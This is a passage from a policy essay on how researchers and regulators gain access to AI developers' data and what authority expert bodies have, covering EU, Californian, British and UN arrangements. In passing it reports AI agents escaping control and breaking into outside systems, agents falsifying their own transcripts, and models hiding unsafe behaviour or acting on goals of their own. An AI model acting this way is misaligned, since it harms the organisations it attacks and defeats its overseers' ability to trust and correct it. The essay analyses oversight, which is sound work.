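The argument depends on openness being only a small burden. Suppose a company loses the equivalent of 15 points from an evaluation, through delays, staff time and the risk of leaks. The company with 90 still benefits from opening up, because it gains 30 points of reputation, and so does the company with 70, which gains 20. But the company with 50 would gain only 10, so it stays closed, and outsiders can't tell it apart from the company with 30. Voluntary access then fails for the two companies that outsiders most need to examine.

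The public also finds it hard to interpret a refusal. A company can say that the release date was too close, that it had already chosen a different evaluator, or that its trade secrets were at risk, and any of these might be true. Customers who can't tell whether the stated reason is honest won't punish the company much for refusing.

Companies could make voluntary access more informative by using standard contracts and secure rooms, which would make access easier to grant, and by publishing their refusals. If developers agreed to publish every request from a qualified evaluator and their response to it, outsiders could see any pattern of refusals. But the list would itself be voluntary, and companies with more to hide would have less reason to keep one.

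## Data that the law requires companies to give

A legal right of access makes refusal costly for a company. In the example of the four AI companies, those that would have scored 50 and 30 stayed closed because an evaluation was as bad for each of them as losing 15 points. If refusing also carried an expected penalty of more than 5 points, the company that would have scored 50 would open up. The public could then infer the last company's score either way, so only an expected penalty of more than 15 points would make that company open up. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so even a huge fine has little effect if nobody enforces it.

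The European Union has gone furthest in creating such rights, first for social media and then for AI.

### How a researcher gets data from a platform

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022 to regulate online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Under Article 40, researchers have a right to data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, provided they study "systemic risks" such as illegal content or interference in elections. They can ask a platform directly for data that anyone can see, such as public posts. Article 40(4) also covers non-public data, and the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, gives personal recommendation histories and internal documents as examples. For these, a regulator has to approve the researcher first:

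1. The researcher applies through the European Commission's online portal. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can keep the data secure, and promise to publish her results free of charge.
2. A Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the Act, assesses the application. She can apply in her own country, but its coordinator only gives an opinion. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision.
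3. That coordinator checks whether the data are necessary and proportionate for the research, and has about 80 working days to decide.
4. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request that sets a deadline and a method of access.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative.
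6. The coordinator has another 15 days to accept or reject the changes.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video app recommends extreme diets to teenage girls. Public posts don't show this, so she needs recommendation records broken down by age. She doesn't need names or private messages, so a request for them would fail the necessity test. Her request must also be proportionate, which means weighing what she would learn against the burden on the platform and its users. A request for six months of records from 50,000 accounts might pass, but a request for five years of everyone's records would not.

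The coordinator can send harmless statistics as a file and keep sensitive records in a secure processing environment, a locked computer system sometimes called a data vault. The researcher can analyze the records there but can't take them away. The operator can log what she does and check her results before releasing them.

The main difference from the Meta studies of the 2020 election is that the platform no longer decides which researchers get access or whether its own objections succeed. Platforms also have to publish catalogues of their data, which should help researchers who don't know what to ask for, though the platforms write these catalogues themselves and can leave things out.

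### The first applications

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Their request included the company's internal moderation guidelines and posts that users had reported. The Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, rejected the application on 19 February 2026. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don't succeed* that it failed five of the seven criteria.

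Both applicants worked full time at Dutch universities, but they could not prove this to the Irish regulator because they had sent documents in a language it does not officially use. They had applied through the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch law to govern the decision. The regulator also wanted more evidence of their independence from commercial interests, their data security, their need for the data, and how they would publish results without exposing personal information.

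Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They treated the application like a request for a research grant, when it was a legal procedure that a company could later challenge in court, and they applied before the Irish regulator published its guidance. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers and its data protection and security officers from the start. This advice is sensible but favours large institutions, because a small expert body could easily lack such staff.

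By 19 May 2026, coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so one national authority handles most of the work. The coordinators were still assessing the applications, and the Commission said its meeting with the platforms that day would help launch the first requests, so few if any requests had reached a platform nearly seven months after the portal opened. METR, by contrast, published its Hugging Face report four weeks after OpenAI agreed to the investigation.

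Enforcement has so far concerned the simpler right to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data, and it has accepted commitments from the marketplace AliExpress. The fine also shows that enforcement can provoke political opposition. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, report that Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's reasoning and presented it as a "secret censorship decision".

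### The Commission's powers over AI models

Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines. For AI models, the EU relies on the AI Act, which gives powers of access to the Commission and its AI Office rather than to researchers. The Commission has been able to use these powers against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

| Power | What the EU can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
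| Information requests (Article 91) | The documents that developers must keep under the Act, and anything else needed to assess compliance | Officials have to know what to ask for |
| Model evaluations (Article 92) | Access to the model itself, including source code | Available when information requests aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks |
| Inspections (Article 75a) | Premises, records and explanations from staff | Cover certain AI systems, and only premises in the EU |

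In July 2026, the European Commission set out the details of model evaluations in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the ability to inspect and change the model's state while using it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation. As written, the regulation provides for at least as much access as any company has granted voluntarily.

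The Commission can also make a developer stop logging what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could read the evaluators' requests about nerve agents and train its model to refuse those particular requests.

Independent experts can carry out these evaluations on the Commission's behalf. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider, as well as any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider being evaluated can object that an expert isn't independent or competent, but it can't choose a replacement. This removes much of the pressure in the auditor's inequality, although an expert who hopes to work for the provider the following year still has a reason to be lenient.

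The inspection power came with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The package postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

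Under the final text of the amendments from the Council of the European Union (2026), officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff, seal its offices and order it to preserve data. If a company resists, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover, which is about €1.4 million for a company that takes in €10 billion a year. But the power covers AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer has built on its own model, and the premises must be in the EU. An inspector could visit OpenAI's office in Dublin but not its headquarters in San Francisco, where the engineers who trained the model are more likely to be.

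### The first information requests

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical discussions between the AI Office and developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where those discussions aren't sufficient. This could combine the speed of voluntary access with the threat of formal enforcement, but it could also let a developer draw out the discussions for months.

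The office soon used these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, reports that officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission could at least ask about the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, which OpenAI had excluded from METR's investigation.

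It is less clear whether the companies had to answer. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 91*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model. However, the Act does apply to some activity before release, because a developer has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model in development will be among the most advanced. If the exclusion covers such incidents, the right of access begins only after some of the most useful evidence already exists.

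On 4 December, Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations over the incidents, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An office with few staff is less likely to enforce the rules. A developer with a yearly turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, but if it puts the chance of the maximum fine at 5%, the expected penalty is €15 million, or about 13 hours of sales.

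### The scientific panel's route to data

The AI Act also created a scientific panel, the closest thing in current law to an independent expert body with access to developers' data. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for chair. Most members work at universities, and others come from public bodies, independent research and civil society.

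*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, and it requires them to publish their interests. The European Commission's list of members includes Yoshua Bengio, Miles Brundage and Markus Anderljung, who have all helped write codes or proposals for the same field. It also includes Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which tests models that developers choose to share. Their membership breaks no rule, but it shows how hard it is to find 60 people who understand frontier models and have no ties to those who build or test them.

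The panel's strongest formal power is the "qualified alert", which it can issue if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert lets the AI Office demand information, evaluate the model or require changes. An alert needs a majority of the members, which means at least 31 votes from a full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert and can close it without acting.

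To obtain a developer's data, the panel goes through the AI Office too:

1. The Commission appoints one member as rapporteur for a task, usually with two others as contributors.
2. At least a third of the members, 20 on a full panel, authorise the rapporteur to ask for information.
3. The rapporteur shows that the task is impossible without the data and that the request goes no further than necessary.
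4. The AI Office weighs the request against the developer's trade secrets and decides within two weeks.
5. If it agrees, the Commission sends the developer a formal request.
6. Only the rapporteur and contributors see the answer, for a limited time and through a secure system.

The panel's tasks include helping to develop methods and benchmarks for evaluating models, so it could use this route for work close to writing standards. For example, a rapporteur working on a nerve agent benchmark could ask how often users disguise requests about nerve agents and which disguises succeed. But the panel can only ask, and its access depends on the AI Office's permission instead of the developer's. This is an improvement if the office wants the answer, but it helps little if the office would rather avoid a dispute.

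Restricting the data to three people also creates the problem Cotra raised about trusted evaluators. The other 57 members would have to judge the benchmark without seeing the evidence behind it. They could ask for a summary of the data, but if the rapporteur had misread the records, the summary would probably repeat the mistake.

The panel is still new. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping their developers' control, and met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission doesn't appear to have publicised any alert from the panel.

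### What California receives

California's SB 53 requires developers to send confidential reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services on a schedule, so officials don't have to know what to ask for. The full set of duties applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| What the developer must provide | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risks | The public | Updated at least once a year |
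| A report on a new model, with summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role | The public | By the time of release |
| A summary of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing |
| A report of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

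The duty to assess internal use could cover a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, however European lawyers interpret the AI Act. But the state gets a summary written by the developer. A company could truthfully report that it had assessed the risk of its agents escaping and found it low, and officials would have no transcripts to check that against.

In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues describe SB 53's design as an answer to an "evidence dilemma": if lawmakers act too early, they may entrench bad rules, but if they wait, people may get hurt. The law is supposed to produce evidence for later laws. It also lets government bodies verify what companies claim, but it doesn't give the state the right to test a model or read its logs. The attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation if it makes false statements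 or ignores its own framework. The law also protects employees who report dangers. They may be the state's best source, because they can see whether the company does what it says publicly.

Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years. Singer and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One contributor to their report has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

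### Britain's missing right

Britain has one of the world's strongest public testing institutes, AISI, but no law requires companies to give it models to test. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put this lack of statutory access second on its list of ten gaps and recommended legal powers to fill it. The committee credited AISI's achievements to voluntary cooperation and skilled staff, but said that cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Two months earlier, Anthropic had shown that access was not guaranteed by declining to submit its latest model to a leading British institute.

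The committee also wants compulsory incident reporting, evidence of safety before release and a power to halt deployment. These measures matter to access because an institute that can only write to the company about a danger it finds may have more trouble getting the next model.

The best argument against giving AISI such powers is that companies might stop talking to it freely. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommended establishing AISI in law as an independent technical body, but warned that making it a regulator would threaten the trust placed in it. At the time, the government was reportedly drafting a bill that would make AISI independent and companies' voluntary promises binding, but two years later Britain still has no law on frontier AI safety.

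Parliament could avoid some of the conflict by giving a regulator the power to demand access and punish refusals, while AISI does the testing. The companies' engineers might still be more guarded than they are now, because AISI's findings could reach the regulator. That seems an acceptable drawback if the alternative is no access at all. But Britain would have to be a valuable enough market for an American developer to obey the law instead of leaving.

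### Trade secrets

A developer's training methods may be worth billions of euros, and a competitor could use them without revealing their source. The law can limit who sees a secret and what they do with it. Experts working for the Commission must maintain security procedures and keep what they learn confidential, and under EU law their duty of secrecy continues after their appointment ends. When the Commission builds a case against a developer, it can show the unredacted file to named outside lawyers and technical experts while keeping other companies' secrets from the developer's own staff.

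Reports can also have tiers, like the full and public versions that Kalkar and colleagues propose. A standards committee could get a version between these two, with evidence about which safeguards fail but not the code that implements them.

Some disputes remain even with these protections. Suppose an evaluator asks for the code of a filter that removes chemistry papers from the training data. The company says the code is secret and offers the filter's decisions on 10,000 sample papers instead. Under the binding arbitration that Kalkar and colleagues propose, an outsider would decide whether the sample answers the evaluator's question. The sample probably would if she only wanted to know how much dangerous material the filter misses, but not if she suspected that someone had switched the filter off for part of the training. Article 40 similarly requires a platform to offer an alternative,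 but the regulator that approved the request rules on the objection, and it has more reason than an arbitrator would to defend the earlier decision.

Arbitration also has to be quick. Article 40's two 15-day periods total 30 days, slightly longer than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as enough for most evaluations. A company could therefore lose every dispute and still use up the evaluator's time. A five-day limit on arbitration would help, as would a rule that time spent in a dispute doesn't count toward the evaluation period. But that rule might delay the release, which would give the evaluator leverage over the company.

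These measures can't make an expert forget what she has learned. If she later joins a competitor, she can use her knowledge of which approaches aren't worth trying without breaking her promise in any way that a court could prove. Standards can also reveal secrets. If a committee requires a particular kind of filter because it worked well at Google, every other developer learns what Google uses. The committee could instead specify the result, such as no more than one failure in 1,000 requests, and let each company decide how to achieve it. That wouldn't work for standards on record-keeping or internal procedure, because their purpose is to specify the method.

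### Users' privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. A right of access to usage logs could expose these details to strangers. Removing users' names isn't enough to protect them, because someone who describes her job, her town and her divorce has more or less identified herself.

Sharing counts is safer than sharing conversations, but even counts can reveal what one person did. If seven people in a village asked about a drug, but only six did when one resident is excluded, then that resident asked. Adding random noise to each count hides the difference. If the noise typically changes a count by about seven, a total of 50,000 requests would be off by 0.014%, which hardly matters. But a total of ten successful requests for a nerve agent recipe would be off by 70%, which could ruin the estimate. The noise therefore most distorts the counts of rare and serious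 failures, which a safety standard most needs to get right.

A secure environment could avoid this problem by letting a few vetted analysts work with the exact counts and publish only rounded ones, or say whether the failure rate was above or below a limit. They could also check a sample of conversations without copying them. Users would still have to trust those analysts and whoever runs the system. Some business customers pay for a service that keeps no logs, so there may be nothing to examine. A law could require companies to keep such records, but that would create a new store of private conversations.

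### Spies

The most serious security objection is that a body with access to every leading model would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance per year of losing their model's weights to thieves, and the thefts are independent. The chance of losing all five in the same year is about three in a billion. If an expert body then stores copies of all five models and has the same 2% chance of a break-in, the risk to each model nearly doubles, to just under 4%. The chance of losing all five together rises to about 2%. (The percentages are invented, and the developers' real figures could be much worse.)

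On-site inspection avoids most of this. Evaluators can test the model on the developer's machines, in a secure room, and leave without the weights. The EU regulation allows for such internal access, and in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asks experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations. The body would then hold temporary permissions instead of models. Its experts could still be bribed, threatened or planted by a foreign government, as developers' employees can.

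Remote access falls somewhere in between. A spy who stole an evaluator's password might get everything an employee can reach. The Commission can switch off the developer's logs to protect the test, but this could make the intruder harder to notice. The Commission, or a third party that both sides trust, could instead keep a record that the developer could see only after a suspected break-in.

The findings also need protection. To write a standard for disguised requests, an expert body has to know which disguises work on which models, and a current list would be useful to a poisoner even if every model's weights were secure. The body could keep each company's results separate, wait for repairs before combining them, and delete details it no longer needed. But some weaknesses take months to repair and others have no known fix, so the people writing the standard would need the list of those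 while it was still dangerous.

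## What authority an expert body can have

METR's investigators read about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI's agents but had no power to make the company change anything. A body's authority is the effect its findings have on what companies may do, and access to data doesn't guarantee it. The table lists the main forms of authority in rough order of strength.

| Form of authority | What follows from an unfavourable finding | Example |
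|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing, unless somebody chooses to act on it | The International AI Safety Report |
| A public judgement | Somebody has to reply in public | Recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board |
| A presumption of compliance | A company that departs from the body's standard has to prove in another way that it obeys the law | Europe's harmonised standards |
| Evidence in court | Victims can use it to argue that the company was careless | Safety standards in negligence cases |
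| A condition of sale | The company can't sell the product | Airworthiness certificates |
| A power to stop | The company has to halt the training, internal use or sale of a model | The blocking power that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026 |

The order is rough because a large damages award could hurt a company more than a two-week delay to a release. One body can have several kinds of authority. Meta has agreed to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, for example, but it only has to reply to the board's recommendations on policy. A private body can have the stronger forms if a law delegates them to it, as American law does with FINRA.

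The National Transportation Safety Board has considerable authority even though it doesn't regulate anyone. It investigates crashes and can compel evidence, but it can't change a safety rule. The Secretary of Transportation must respond in writing to each of the board's recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, which victims' families and journalists can check. The EU's scientific panel on AI comes close to this arrangement because the AI Office has to process its alerts, though the panel can't require a developer to answer it directly.

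### How a European standard gains legal effect

JTC 21, the committee drafting Europe's AI standards, can't fine a company or ban a product. Its standards can still change who has to prove what, through the following process:

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard that covers particular requirements of a law.
2. The committee drafts the standard, and national standards bodies vote on it.
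3. The Commission checks the text against its request and the law.
4. If the text passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Authorities must then presume that a product which meets this "harmonised" standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

Suppose a harmonised standard required a model to refuse all of 3,000 disguised requests about nerve agents. If a model passed but an authority still thought it broke the law, the authority would have to prove it. A competing developer could use its own test of 500 requests instead, but would have to persuade the authority that 500 were enough.

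The presumption can also spare companies an outside check. Under the AI Act, companies that sell certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition software, can assess their own products only if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, an outside assessor must assess them.

The committee's authority depends on the Commission, which can refuse to publish a reference to a standard, restrict it or withdraw it later. In a 2016 case about defective building stone, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the public had an overriding interest in seeing several such standards, mostly on toy safety, that standards bodies had been selling. A committee therefore has a weaker claim to treat its text as a private product when that text has legal effect.

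### Standards as evidence in court

A standard that merely describes what AI developers already do wouldn't necessarily protect them in an American court, judging by a 1932 ruling on two tugboats. The tugs had lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey in 1928, and neither had a working radio to receive the weather warnings. Few tugs carried one at the time, but Judge Learned Hand found the two at fault because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

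Hand later put the test for negligence as an inequality. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year and removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. It saves an expected $10 million a year, so a developer that left it out looks careless. An expert body can help a court by estimating P. Without such an estimate, the victims' lawyers would have to find the figure in the company's own files.

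Lawmakers could strengthen this form of authority by shielding companies from lawsuits if they follow an approved standard. That would encourage companies to follow it, but if the standard was lax, people harmed might get no compensation. Amodei opposes such protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that compliance with AI legislation alone shouldn't protect companies from liability, and that liability alone isn't enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. A company worth $50 billion can't pay for $500 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent such a disaster.

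### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, but the experts who write it have full discretion over its content. They summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. They can't demand data from developers, so they can describe a company's private test only if somebody discloses the result.

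The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, and the United States declined to back it. One risk it discussed was that future systems might conceal unsafe behaviour during tests. By July, agents at OpenAI were falsifying parts of their own transcripts.

The report's influence is easiest to trace in policy language. The first edition, in 2025, described the "evidence dilemma" that Carnegie Endowment analysts later used to explain California's SB 53. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, also helped write the EU's Code of Practice, though that may be due more to his own standing than to the report's. No company appears to have publicly delayed or changed a model because of the report.

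### The UN panel

The UN has a newer advisory body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and, according to Minkara, come from academia, the private sector, civil society, government and international organisations. The Secretary-General picked them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, according to the Inquirer. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

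The panel had very little authority, although the American delegate called its selection "nontransparent" and refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies". UN General Assembly's *A/RES/79/325* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, requires it to synthesise and analyse existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter thematic briefs where it thinks them necessary. The panel's mandate does not let it order a company to hand over records.

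The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the full report is due in 2027. According to the United Nations (2026), the preliminary report covered seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety, and warned that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. Governments discussed it in Geneva the following week.

The panel's first thematic brief, on 21 September, dealt with the Hugging Face attack. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its argument. Loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and the panel found all three in the attack. The immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they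 do.

OpenAI had not let METR investigate how training had produced the agents' behaviour, and the panel had no power to reopen that question. It could only compare the incident with wider research on misbehaving agents. The more serious concern may well be right, but the best evidence for or against it is probably in OpenAI's training records.

Even an expert body with a weak mandate can face questions about its independence, as the UN's AI panel has. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the brief treats corporate misconduct as a technical mystery and sidelines companies' legal liability. It also calls the panel's structure opaque. Virginia Dignum had earlier opposed a passage on losing control of AI in the EU expert group's ethics guidelines, so part of this disagreement is old. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts'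 of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assessed.

The brief does not seem to have led to the White House accord, which six companies signed eight days later. Amodei had published his call for oversight on 12 September, nine days before the brief, and other developers' leaders had already backed him. The American government had also voted against the panel's members. So far, the brief seems to have informed the debate without changing any company's obligations.

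### Whether governments should approve the text

The UN panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which also assesses published research and can't compel anyone to act. The main difference is how much control governments have over the wording. IPCC scientists write long technical reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the authors check that each sentence still matches the science.

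Governments find it harder to dismiss a summary they have all accepted, but the need for their acceptance also lets them remove awkward material. In 2014, governments cut figures showing emissions by country income group from one summary, though the figures stayed in the longer report.

The AI bodies differ in that neither gives governments a vote on the wording of its reports. The International AI Safety Report needs no government's approval, so the United States could withhold its support but couldn't delete a sentence. The UN panel presents its annual report to an intergovernmental meeting and gives updates up to twice a year "to hear views", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

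Advice can have large effects when governments want to use it. In 2018 the IPCC found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050, and many governments then adopted targets for that year. The evidence helped, and line-by-line approval by governments may have too. Climate scientists can use temperature and satellite records that public institutions largely own and publish, whereas AI developers hold the logs and training records that an AI panel would need. Government approval wouldn't give the panel access to those records. It would also be slow for a field in which METR's understanding of one attack changed substantially within three weeks.

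### Trust and power

Companies have much more reason to fight an expert body that can stop a product than one that can only advise. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $20 million a day. A 60-day delay would cost the developer $1.2 billion in revenue, so spending $50 million on lawyers and lobbyists would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a delay by just over 4 percentage points. If the body can only publish a report that would cost the developer $10 million in sales, lobbying can't be worth more than $10 million.

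Workplace safety in the United States shows both sides of this trade-off. In 1970 Congress created a research institute, NIOSH, to recommend limits on hazards at work, and a regulator, OSHA, to set binding ones. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. Industry sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit because OSHA hadn't shown that the old one left workers at significant risk. OSHA didn't bring the stricter limit back until 1987. NIOSH later recommended 0.1 parts per million, but employers could legally ignore that limit, so they had no need to sue.

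The Tony Blair Institute relies on the same trade-off when it argues that AISI should not become a regulator. It cites the National Data Guardian as a British precedent for giving enforcement to another body. The Guardian publishes guidance on health data, while the Information Commissioner has the regulatory powers. The institute also warns against leaving a body's status informal. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was supposed to become independent and never did, which the institute thinks made the centre less effective.

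The argument supports keeping enforcement out of AISI, but not making its access depend on the companies' goodwill. NIOSH isn't a regulator either, yet the 1970 law lets it enter workplaces and question employers.

In September 2024 the institute also assumed that the security risks from models at the time were limited and didn't yet justify restrictive rules, and it left open whether Britain needed a new regulator soon. Models have since broken into other organisations' systems, which undermines that assumption and makes the case for a separate regulator more urgent.

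### Which jobs need a public body

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared audits in nine settings to see when governments do the work themselves. Eight were American and covered aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth was the EU's system for large online platforms. For each, they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

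Public bodies were more involved when the information was sensitive, checking a company's claims was expensive, the risks were uncertain, and outsiders could suffer serious harm. They also did more in industries with few companies. In aviation, they took a large part in developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and public bodies only supervised them.

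Under this pattern, public bodies would have a direct role in the most safety-critical AI tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. For example, a government laboratory would test what a model can do without its safeguards, while private firms could run black-box tests and check a company's security and management under public supervision. Stein and colleagues think the tests could be developed jointly, which would let developers contribute their knowledge. They estimate that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff. At $200,000 each, 300 people would cost $60 million a year, six times CAISI's reported budget.

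The study describes who does the work but doesn't measure how well the audits prevent harm. It also uses crude measures, such as the length of an industry's ISO standards as part of its measure of uncertainty about risks, and the number of Google News results as its measure of public concern. Even in aviation, an agency's formal responsibility can hide how much it relies on a company. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

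Besides audits, the work includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and punishing violations. These tasks belong to public bodies, because voters can't remove a private expert who decides badly.

### Amodei's proposal to block risky training

Developers disagree about how much authority an outside evaluator should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares two plans from June 2026. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. Under Anthropic's plan, modelled on aviation, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

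In November, Amodei proposed that the government should also be able to stop training and internal use. A condition of sale covers only what a company sells. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, so a licence required before release would not have stopped them.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the main provisions:

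- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- Evaluators inside the companies would get roughly the same access as employees.
- The government could block training, internal use or release if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", following a well-defined administrative process.
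- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

The American government has shown that it can stop a model without such a process. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that the government used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026 after a warning from Amazon. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that two leading American models were offline worldwide for 18 days that month. An unnamed official then told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. A company in that position would want to know what the test was, who had run it and how to appeal.

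Even with a well-defined process, someone still has to decide what risk is unacceptable. Lifland, whose AI Futures Project forecasts AI development, thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable given the state of the science, but he would rather the government made them than the companies. He would prefer capping the computing power that companies use for AI research to blocking models by their capabilities, because blocking requires someone to judge whether safeguards have kept up. A cap would be easier to check, though computing power is only a rough measure of danger.

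The waiting period also avoids some of that difficulty, since it applies without anyone having to prove that a particular model is dangerous. Sixty days is about 43 working days, roughly twice what the EU's Code of Practice treats as enough for most evaluations. Using his model, Lifland estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, though this estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait, which he estimates would gain about two weeks if the company kept it up.

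*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smaller first step, in which a company publishes who inside it can stop a model and whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. Contracts would later give an outsider the power to stop a model, and laws would make the arrangement permanent. The paper reviews fifty older safeguards, such as emergency halts on stock exchanges, and finds that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted alone. Because the review covers only safeguards that lasted, it can't show how many similar first steps failed to develop further, but publishing who can stop a model would require little of a developer.

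### The charge of regulatory capture

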